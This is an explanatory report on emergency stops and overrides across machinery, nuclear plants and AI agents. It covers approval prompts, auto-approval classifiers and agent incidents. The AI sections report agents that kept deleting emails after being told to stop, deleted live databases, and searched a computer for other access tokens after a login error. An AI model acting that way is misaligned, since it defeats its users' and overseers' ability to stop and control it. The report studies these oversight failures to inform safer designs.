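Companies must also report each *immobilisation*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 96% of Waymo's long stops in December would not meet that definition, because the cars eventually drove on. A car could block a junction for half an hour while waiting for an agent and never appear in these reports. The utilities commission collects data on stops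 of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and that publishing it would help competitors. The first argument has some force against critics who treat every request as a failure of autonomy. But to judge whether the staff could cope with a blackout, city officials would need to know how many requests arrive in the busiest hour, how long agents spend on them, and how long the slowest replies take.

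Markey has announced a bill that covers remote agents' location, qualifications and network delay, and includes reporting requirements. San Francisco wants regulators to make companies write emergency plans, expand them as their fleets grow, and test them in exercises with local agencies. KQED reports that Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who questioned Waymo at the March hearing, submitted a letter of inquiry about a traffic breakdown on 4 July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect.

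## Emergency stops on machines and manual backups in nuclear plants

When a worker sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine, she has no time to think about how stopping it will affect the motor or the product. The designers have to settle that beforehand, so that she only needs to press the red button. Nuclear engineers also provide manual overrides, but mainly in case the automatic system fails to act.

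### What the red button has to do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. It covers almost all machines, excluding hand-held or hand-operated machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A single human action must trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, so an operator who has lost track of the mode can still use it. It must not interfere with other safety measures, such as fire suppression or mechanisms for freeing trapped people.

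An emergency stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by releasing the button. Resetting must not restart the machine, so if a worker is still reaching inside when a colleague releases the button, nothing should move until someone gives a separate start command. But the colleague could give that command too, and ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start.

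The standard also requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". This leaves the operator little to choose in the five steps of an override. The designer also tries to make a mistaken press nearly harmless, as it is when a pilot puts on an oxygen mask for a false alarm, so that people can press the button when they only suspect danger. A false alarm still loses production time.

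Each emergency stop button has a *span of control*, the predetermined section of machinery that it stops. On a long production line, this lets unaffected machines keep running, but a worker has to know whether the nearest button covers the machine that needs to be stopped. The crew of the McCain had a similar difficulty with an emergency button whose effect depended on where the sailor stood.

A person may also be too slow. If a robot arm moves at 2 metres per second and a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and press the button, the arm travels 2 metres before the stop begins. ISO therefore treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards and forbids designers from substituting it for them.

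### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, from a manual by the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, describes them in similar terms.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system removes power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | Off |
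| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

According to *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, only stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies. A machine that still has power after stopping could move again because of a fault or a stray command. Designers choose between categories 0 and 1 by assessing each machine's risks.

A Category 0 stop is quicker and simpler, but cutting all the power can create a new danger. Suppose a robot is swinging a 20-kilogram casting across a workshop at 2 metres per second, holding it with an electromagnet 1.5 metres above the floor. If the emergency stop cuts all the power, the magnet releases the casting, which falls for about 0.55 seconds, travels 1.1 metres sideways and hits the floor at nearly 6 metres per second. It could hit a colleague the worker was trying to protect by pressing the button.

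Such a design would break ISO's rule that the stop must not create additional hazards. According to the standard, some equipment, including brakes and the magnetic chucks that hold workpieces, may have to keep running. For this robot, the designer could cut power to the arm's motors and leave the magnet on. The arm would also need brakes that hold without power, or it would sag under the load.

Heavy parts may also take longer to stop without power. If an axis is moving at 2 metres per second and friction alone slows it by 0.5 metres per second every second, it takes four seconds and 4 metres to stop. A motor that brakes eight times as hard stops it in half a second and half a metre. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from the manual for an industrial drive, tells people to stay out of the area while an axis coasts down.

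A category 1 stop uses the motors and their controller to brake, so it may fail if either is faulty. The IRC5 robot controller limits this risk by cutting power to the drives after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an excerpt from the controller's manual. A faulty robot could still do a lot of damage in that second. Category 1 is better when uncontrolled stopping is the greater danger, and category 0 is better when a controller fault is the greater danger.

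### A switch that works for either reflex

Guards cannot protect a worker who has to stand beside a moving robot to teach it a new path. She carries a handheld controller, or pendant, with an *enabling switch*, and the robot moves only while she holds the switch. The robot therefore stops if she faints or drops the pendant, whereas an emergency stop works only if someone activates it.

To stop a robot with a simple hold-to-run switch, a frightened worker has to let go. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that people startled by an unexpected movement may grip harder instead. Modern enabling switches therefore have three positions. The robot cannot move when the switch is released, can move when the worker presses it lightly to the middle position, and stops again when the worker squeezes it all the way in.

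The American robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, requires an enabling switch that stops the robot whether the worker lets go or squeezes harder. According to the extract in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, the standard cites tests in which people reacted to an emergency either by releasing an object or by holding on tighter. With this switch, the worker doesn't have to choose the right reflex. By contrast, a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake makes the car go faster by pressing harder.

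When she relaxes her grip after squeezing, the switch passes back through the middle position, which could let the robot move again for a moment. In the device described in Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device*, the contacts stay open on the way back from a full squeeze. She has to release the switch completely and start again.

The switch does not help someone who freezes without changing her grip, or who has not noticed the robot coming towards her. In those cases she needs the pendant's emergency stop, or a colleague who can reach another emergency stop.

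### Relays and programs

The oldest kind of emergency stop contains no software. The button is part of an electrical circuit that holds a relay closed, and the relay supplies power to the motors. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, so the relay opens and the motors lose power. Many faults in the circuit, such as a broken wire, also stop the machine instead of disabling the button. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* reports that NFPA 79, an American machine standard, requires category 0 stops to use non-retentive relays, which open when their control current stops. The circuit can still fail dangerously, for example if the relay's contacts weld together.

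If the button only sends a message to a computer, it won't work when the program that should act on the message has frozen. Designers can guard against this with a *watchdog timer*, a separate device that cuts the power when the program stops sending it a regular signal. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggests a watchdog that does not depend on the main system's software as one possible defence. A watchdog would catch a frozen program, but probably not one that keeps sending the signal while doing the wrong thing.

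Software can adjust the braking to the weight of the load, which a relay cannot do. ISO does not require wires and relays, and it refers designers to a standard for programmable safety systems. A category 1 stop can use software to control the braking and a simple timer to cut the power whether or not the software has worked.

### Why nuclear plants keep manual controls

A nuclear plant's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure. When they pass set limits, it shuts down the reactor or starts emergency equipment, such as cooling pumps. The system has several divisions that do the same job, so that one broken circuit cannot disable it.

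But if every division runs a copy of the same program, they all contain the same mistakes. An unusual plant condition that triggers a hidden defect in one is likely to trigger it in the others. In an earlier version of its guidance, the NRC (2012) warned that software errors "could defeat the redundancy achieved by hardware architecture".

Engineers can seldom rule out such a defect by testing. If they want to dismiss common-cause failure based on tests, the NRC expects those tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A system with only 40 on-off inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations. Trying each one once would take 35 years at 1,000 tests a second, not counting the sequences. The NRC also says that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are. Its reviewers therefore concentrate on what would happen to the plant if one occurred.

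The current policy dates from May 2023 and has four points. Under the first three, a company that wants to install a digital system must assess the plant's defences, analyse each common-cause failure it can postulate, and show that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little risk. The fourth requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are "independent and diverse from the proposed digital I&C [instrumentation and control] system", which the NRC explains as "unlikely to be subject to the same" common-cause failure.

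These controls must let operators start the plant's most important safety functions. In today's American reactors, these include controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and keeping enough coolant in the reactor. The controls must act on a whole system or division, so that an operator can start emergency cooling without setting each valve and pump separately.

The displays matter as much as the controls, because an operator whose screens wrongly show that the cooling has started has no reason to start it by hand. The same fault can cause the problem and hide it, as happened on the Lion Air flights.

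Under the guidance, these backups do not have to be hard-wired or built to the highest safety grade, but they should connect downstream of any equipment that could fail. For example, a manual switch connected directly to a pump's starter can still start the pump when the computer fails, but a switch that sends its signal through the computer cannot. A second digital system could also serve as a backup if it is unlikely to share the first one's defect.

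### A policy that has loosened

A company may propose an alternative to the required manual controls if the plant's design is as safe without them. The NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains that the guidance is for the agency's own reviewers and that the revision imposed nothing on existing plants.

The 2023 policy grew out of a staff request, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), which asked the NRC's commissioners to let companies use risk analysis to decide how much protection a plant needs, including whether it could do without a second automatic system. The commissioners agreed, with changes. Under the resulting guidance, a common-cause failure is not significant if it raises the estimated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year and that of a large early release of radioactivity by less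 than one in ten million per year. A company can assume the failure is certain when making these estimates, so it doesn't have to guess the probability.

This approach is reasonable because an extra system costs money and adds complexity, which may not be worthwhile when the risk is very small. However, the result depends on the plant's risk model. The NRC warns that some models leave out details of the software or the ways systems depend on one another, and a hidden dependence is what causes a common-cause failure.

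The NRC may soon leave more of these judgements to plant owners. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from November, describes a draft that would remove wording from older guidance. The NRC thinks the wording gave owners the mistaken impression that they always needed prior approval to make digital changes to their main protection systems. Existing rules allow such changes without prior approval in some circumstances, and the draft makes clear that owners' assessments should address software common-cause failure. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal, published in July 2026, to change the wider rules.

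There is little American experience to guide these decisions. The energy company Constellation describes its project at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania as the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety system upgrade at an operating US nuclear plant. The NRC has approved the upgrade, and Constellation plans to install the digital control rooms during future refuelling outages.

### What a second path is worth

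Suppose a plant has two ways to start its emergency cooling, and each fails with probability *p* when needed. If their failures were independent, the probability of both failing would be *p*². With *p* = 0.01, that is 0.0001, or 100 times in a million.

Now suppose that a share β of each path's failures comes from a cause that disables both. The common cause occurs with probability β*p*, and each path fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)*p*. The plant loses both if the common cause occurs or if two separate failures coincide, so

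probability that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

This overcounts the cases in which both things happen, but negligibly here. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and the coincidence 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. Adding the second path makes the plant about nine times safer, compared with a hundred times if the two paths were independent.

| Share of failures that are common (β) | Times both paths fail, per million demands |
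|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 198 |
| 0.1 | 1,081 |
| 0.5 | 5,025 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

When β is 0.1, more than 90% of the double failures have a common cause. Adding a third path of the same kind would reduce the total only from 1,081 to about 1,001, because the common cause would disable that path too. Reducing β to 0.01 with two paths would lower the total to 198. An engineer with money for one improvement should therefore usually make the two existing paths less alike rather than add a third.

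Nobody has a well-established value of β for software in reactor protection systems. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, examined two databases of events at nuclear plants. They write that reliable estimates for digital components are still a challenge and recommend that the NRC collect more failure data. The formula is useful for comparing designs, but a design that looks excellent with β = 0.01 could be 25 times worse if the true value is 0.5.

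People can be a common cause too, because an operator who wrongly believes that the cooling is running will use neither path.

### What a second path costs

For every backup, operators have to learn where its controls are, what each one starts, and which display to believe when two show different readings. The NRC asks companies to identify a minimum set of displays and controls for the main safety functions, which should keep the backup small enough to learn.

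The two paths can also send conflicting commands to the same valve. Engineers handle this with a priority device that selects which command reaches the valve, but both paths then depend on that device. The NRC wants safety commands to take priority whenever systems share equipment. This rule doesn't resolve every conflict, because some components have more than one safe state.

A second path also creates another way to start equipment by accident. If each path triggers falsely in 2% of years and either can act alone, the chance of a false activation rises to almost 4% a year. Requiring a signal from both paths would make false activations much rarer, but one broken path could then block a genuine command. On a machine, designers can put a shroud round the emergency stop button so that nobody leans on it by mistake, but the shroud must not get in the way of a person in a hurry.

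False activation at a reactor can be worse than a missed command. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts in only one division while the displays indicate success. Operators may take longer to understand and correct this fault than if the cooling had not started at all.

A backup can also fail because the equipment is not used regularly and operators do not regularly practise using it. The normal controls for a reactor's water level run continuously, so operators soon notice if they break. If a standby system is not safety-grade, the NRC requires companies to show that it will work, but it does not hold similar systems in continuous use to augmented quality standards. The NRC also expects written procedures and training for the manual actions, and evidence that operators can carry them out reliably in the time available.

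Suppose an automatic system fails on one demand in 100, and operators who have practised with the backup fail to use it correctly one time in 20. If the two failures have no common cause, both happen on five demands in 10,000. If operators who have not touched the backup for years fail six times in 20, both happen on 30 demands in 10,000, even with the same equipment. To keep that number low, the plant has to give its crews simulator sessions in which the main screens are wrong or blank and only the backup works.

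## AI agents: approving by habit and failing to stop

A person who works with an AI agent gets little practice at stopping it but may approve its actions dozens of times a day. A coding agent, for example, asks before it runs a command or deletes a file, and the user answers with a keystroke. These actions are usually harmless, so approving them is usually right. Approval then becomes the practised action, and unlike braking in a car, it lets the automation continue.

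An agent has several parts, which may run in different places, so someone who wants to stop it has to stop the right part. A language model chooses each action. A program called a *harness* passes the choice to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sends the results back to the model. The harness may be on the user's laptop and the model in a data centre, while the files the agent is changing are on another company's servers.

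### What each control leaves running

| User's action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a permission prompt | One proposed action | The agent, which may try another route |
| Interrupt the agent | The current run, at once or after the current step | Programs the agent has already started |
| Take over the browser or task | The agent's control of that window or step | Its work elsewhere |
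| Revoke its access | New use of that key or account | The agent itself, with any other keys it holds |
| End the process on the host computer | New actions from that computer | Agents on other machines, and instructions that other systems have already accepted |

An agent that loses its access may look for other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. If the user can reach the agent, stopping it before revoking its keys is therefore safer.

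Feng and colleagues describe two forms of takeover. Users of OpenAI's browser agent Operator could take control of the whole browser, while users of Cocoa, a research system, take over single steps of a shared plan. Operator normally took regular screenshots to monitor its actions, but paused them in watch mode to protect private information on the screen. Returning control to the agent needs as much care as the takeover. If a user takes over to type her password and then returns control, the agent can do more than before because it is working inside her logged-in account.

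### How often people approve

Most of the published data on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires showing them some.

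Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in an approval prompt. It recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

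The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline could also reflect tiredness, or differences between people who had long and short sessions. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it published the result while announcing that automatic approval would become the default. Even so, the refusal rate was only 5%, so these factors would have to have skewed the result greatly for the prompt to be an effective safeguard.

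Older research on other software has produced similar findings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites evidence that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites studies in which Android phone users paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them. The same paper found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

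Norman's account of capture errors suggests why repetition leads users to approve by habit. After a user has approved forty harmless commands, the response is so easily triggered that the forty-first prompt can set it off just by looking like the others. If a dangerous command appears in the same box with the same two buttons, almost nothing interrupts the habit.

Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied how agents handle files by examining 290 reports, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds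 of prompts in a session.

As of June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while experienced users did so in about 9%.

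Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users regularly practise interrupting, unlike people who only answer prompts. But few of these interruptions are emergency stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more guidance, and users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay.

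Interrupting works only while someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch in full. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could keep watching a display where little happens for only half an hour.

The agent can also start the handoff. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions act as takeover requests. Like a Waymo car's requests for help, they do not come when the software is confident in a wrong decision.

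### Asking fewer questions

Asking the user to approve a whole plan instead of each command reduces the number of prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read plans more critically, but not necessarily for danger. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design.

A plan also leaves out details that can matter. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the local ones. A sensible compromise is for the user to approve the plan once and for the agent to ask again before any irreversible step.

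Software can make that selection. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without asking. A second AI model, the classifier, checks riskier actions before they run. It first makes a quick decision about each action, then reasons at length only about those it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot lead it to a bad decision.

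In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

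Suppose ten of every 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. Someone who reviews every action would see one dangerous action per thousand prompts. With the error rates above, a classifier would flag about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions. Roughly one flagged action in six would be dangerous, which is often enough to make the prompts worth reading. The two dangerous actions the classifier missed would run without anyone seeing them.

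A later version of the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic showed its testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so having them review what it let through would have raised the total only to 943. This comparison used obviously dangerous commands and distracted reviewers, so it does not show how a careful engineer would compare with the classifier on a subtle command. Anthropic had earlier accepted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully.

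The coding company Cursor has built a similar system. Its classifier can open project files, so it can read a script before deciding whether to let the agent run it. This addresses uninformative commands but exposes the classifier to any misleading text planted in the files. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. They do not report how many dangerous actions it allows.

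An automatic approver can interrupt users often and still give them almost no protection. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several approvers on tasks that could damage files. One, TS-Guard, blocked 39% of all commands and at least one command in 87% of tasks. Yet it stopped the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, the same rate at which it blocked the harmless counterparts.

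When a classifier blocks an action, the designer also has to decide whom to notify. Claude Code and Cursor both tell the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is available. This demands less of the user's attention, but she takes over only after a series of failed attempts she has not followed, and needs time to find out what the agent was trying to do.

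Some agents also delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives its task as an instruction, so everything in it appears to have the user's authority, even if the first agent made it up. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier both when the first agent delegates the work and when the second returns its results.

Automatic approval is quickly replacing the permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview in March. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they will do this with less practice than before, although the practice they are losing consisted mostly of approving requests.

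### The OpenClaw inbox

With fewer approval prompts, users depend more on being able to stop an agent that is already acting. In February 2026, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent start bulk-deleting emails in her Gmail inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers and can direct by chat message. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept deleting. She had to end the process at her computer, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retells the incident from a press report and a public database.

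The sequence of events comes from her own account, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The causes are less certain. She suggested that the software had condensed a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory and dropped her instruction to ask before acting. This would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it continued after she sent new instructions to stop.

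A stop that travels as a chat message takes effect only after several things have happened:

time to stop = message travels + message waits + model reads it and decides + current action finishes

The phone may have lost its connection, the harness may have held her messages in a queue until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on. An outsider cannot tell which happened without the agent's logs, and each failure would need a different repair. A faster connection, for instance, would not help if the harness held the message in a queue.

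Ending the process avoids the last three steps, because the operating system stops the harness without any input from the model. In this case, the user had to be at the computer to do it. Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second. A user who can end the process from her phone within two seconds loses ten emails, while one who needs a minute to reach the computer loses 300.

It was natural for her to type. People direct such an agent by message, so they also try a message first when they want it to stop. Designers could use this habit by having the harness check for the word "stop" and halt the agent before the message reaches the model. The harness would have to check constantly, even in the middle of a task.

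### Stops that failed and stops that came too late

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University included this case in a study of 695 incidents. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases and kept those in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. They counted chatbots and voice assistants as agents, as well as programs that act on their own. They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several.

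In 42 incidents, someone recognised a problem and tried to stop the system or hand it over, but did not regain control. Of these, 25 involved systems in which the user took part in every step. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. The other 17 are closer to the OpenClaw case. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's program kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and people were already on the road by the time it stopped.

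In another 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to prevent its effect. The agent was acting largely on its own in 54 of them. One involved a Cursor coding agent doing routine work in a test environment for the company PocketOS. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete the company's live database. In roughly nine seconds, it deleted the database and all backups of the storage that held it.

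An alert driver can act within three seconds of a chime, but nobody at PocketOS received a warning. Anyone watching would have had nine seconds to read the command, realise that it affected the live system, and interrupt it, so a better stop button would hardly have helped. Restricting the token to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and keeping backups beyond that token's reach would have removed the common-cause failure.

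These counts cover only reported cases, so they cannot be turned into rates. The 42 cases are 6% of the 695, but that is not the failure rate for attempts to stop an agent, because people seldom report a stop that works. Journalists and databases also favour severe and unusual cases. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all.

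Neither database records how much the agent did between the last human input and the harm, or whether it had to pass a checkpoint. Investigators of the two 737 MAX accidents could count the seconds between events because the aircraft carried recorders, but for most agent incidents the public record is a news story.

### Stopping an agent from outside

People who regained control in these incidents generally did so by a different route from the one they used to give instructions. A man in Germany could not silence his Amazon Alexa from his phone when it began playing loud music at 2 am, and it stopped only when police entered his flat and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues conclude that users can easily hand over authority to an agent but have almost no way to limit that authority short of switching the agent off.

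The same weakness affects rules that people set in advance. A founder using Replit's coding agent repeatedly told it not to change anything, but it deleted his company's live database. A prohibition in a prompt is text in the model's input, and other text in that input can outweigh it. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete the database, the database will reject the command regardless of the model's output.

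A stop sent as a message works only if the model interprets it correctly and acts on it. The model might also ignore the message or work around it, so there is good reason to enforce the stop outside the model. The harness can refuse to pass on further actions, the operating system can end the harness, a firewall can cut the harness's connection, and the services it uses can reject its keys. These measures still depend on software, but they don't need the model's cooperation.

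In a statement on AI agents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep an emergency shutdown with which they can rapidly "pull the plug", CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) dates the statement to 20 August 2026. The most useful part of the advice, as an opinion article in Gulf News explains it, is that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough. Organisations may also have to restrict the agent's network access and break its link to the computers that run the model.

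Cutting the link between the harness and the model helps when an agent runs on several machines, or when nobody can quickly find the process to end. The harness then gets no new decisions, but a script that the agent has already started will run to the end unless someone stops it as well. Cutting network access would stop the script from reaching other systems, but the script could still delete files on the computer it runs on.

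An organisation can revoke an agent's access only if it knows what access the agent has. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency wants organisations to include every key, access grant and logged-in session when they assess the damage an agent could do. The person in charge can also use this list to see what to revoke after stopping the agent. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC and other agencies goes further, advising organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

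Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent. In earlier guidance, the NCSC told organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In its August statement, the NCSC advised organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, Infosecurity Magazine reports. All of this is advice, unlike the shutdown requirements that some legislators have proposed.

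Gulf News reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule's strength is that it still works when the person on call is asleep, because the activity pauses if nobody responds. Thirty minutes may be reasonable for investigating a suspicious pattern, but the deletion at PocketOS would have finished within the first minute.

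### Why stopping does not undo

Stopping an agent at once can leave its work half done. Suppose it is moving money between two accounts and has taken £500 from one but not yet added it to the other. If the user ends the process at that moment, the money is in neither account. If the harness finishes the step first, the accounts balance, but the user may have been trying to prevent the transfer. Machine designers make a similar choice between cutting the power and braking under control. Databases offer a better option by treating both changes as a single transaction, which either completes or changes nothing.

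Stopping an agent may not stop instructions it has already sent. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment order to another system. Stopping the agent does not cancel the order, and staff have to find out whether it is still pending. If the agent has been altering customer records, stopping it prevents further changes but does not undo the wrong ones.

Whether anyone can reverse an agent's action depends on what remains afterward. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed. It could not restore her place because the queue had moved on.

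Engineers can keep enough information to reverse changes to files. *Shall We Approve?* reports tests of YoloFS, a file system from which an agent can restore earlier versions. The agent did so at least once in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it restored nothing, 33 ended in harm. This comparison overstates the benefit of undo, because an agent restores files only if it has noticed that something is wrong. Undo was available in every run, but 36 of the 102, about a third, still ended in harm.

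Restoring files cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions developers' agents took through its service appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in its sample of almost a million. Claude classified the actions from limited context, so the figure is rough.

Designers can give people more time by delaying the effects of such actions. An email program can hold each message for a minute before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month. If her emails had been deleted this way, the OpenClaw user could have stopped the agent late and still recovered them. The delay has to apply to every command the agent might use, since Antigravity's user had a recycle bin and lost the files anyway.

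Restarting a stopped agent needs a separate decision, because an agent that resumes its old task list may go straight back to the task that made somebody stop it. Gulf News recommends that staff first check unfinished transactions, correct the records and look for scheduled work that is still active. It also recommends that the organisation agree in advance who may approve the restart. On a factory machine, releasing the emergency stop must not set anything moving. An agent's harness could likewise wait after a stop until the user has seen what the agent did and chosen which tasks to continue.

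## Laws and proposals that require a way to stop AI

Britain's cyber agency can only advise organisations to keep a way of stopping their agents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a way to stop AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess people for loans, or act as safety components in products such as lifts. Because the classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, it would usually exclude email assistants and coding agents. The law would therefore probably not have covered the OpenClaw agent, which reportedly ignored a confirmation step (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

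### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The Act divides this work between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

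The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists what the system must enable these people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly |
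| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state |

Clauses (d) and (e) describe different kinds of override. Suppose the software wrongly rejects applicants who have taken a career break. A recruiter who spots one such rejection can reverse it under clause (d). If she realises that the whole ranking is wrong, she can stop the software under clause (e), but she still has to reverse the rejections it has already made.

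Clause (b) requires only awareness. A provider could explain automation bias in the manual and never learn whether recruiters catch a bad ranking. The provider would learn more by inserting some bad rankings into their work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities. A second reviewer helps catch careless errors, but both reviewers may make the same mistake if they work from the same blurred image.

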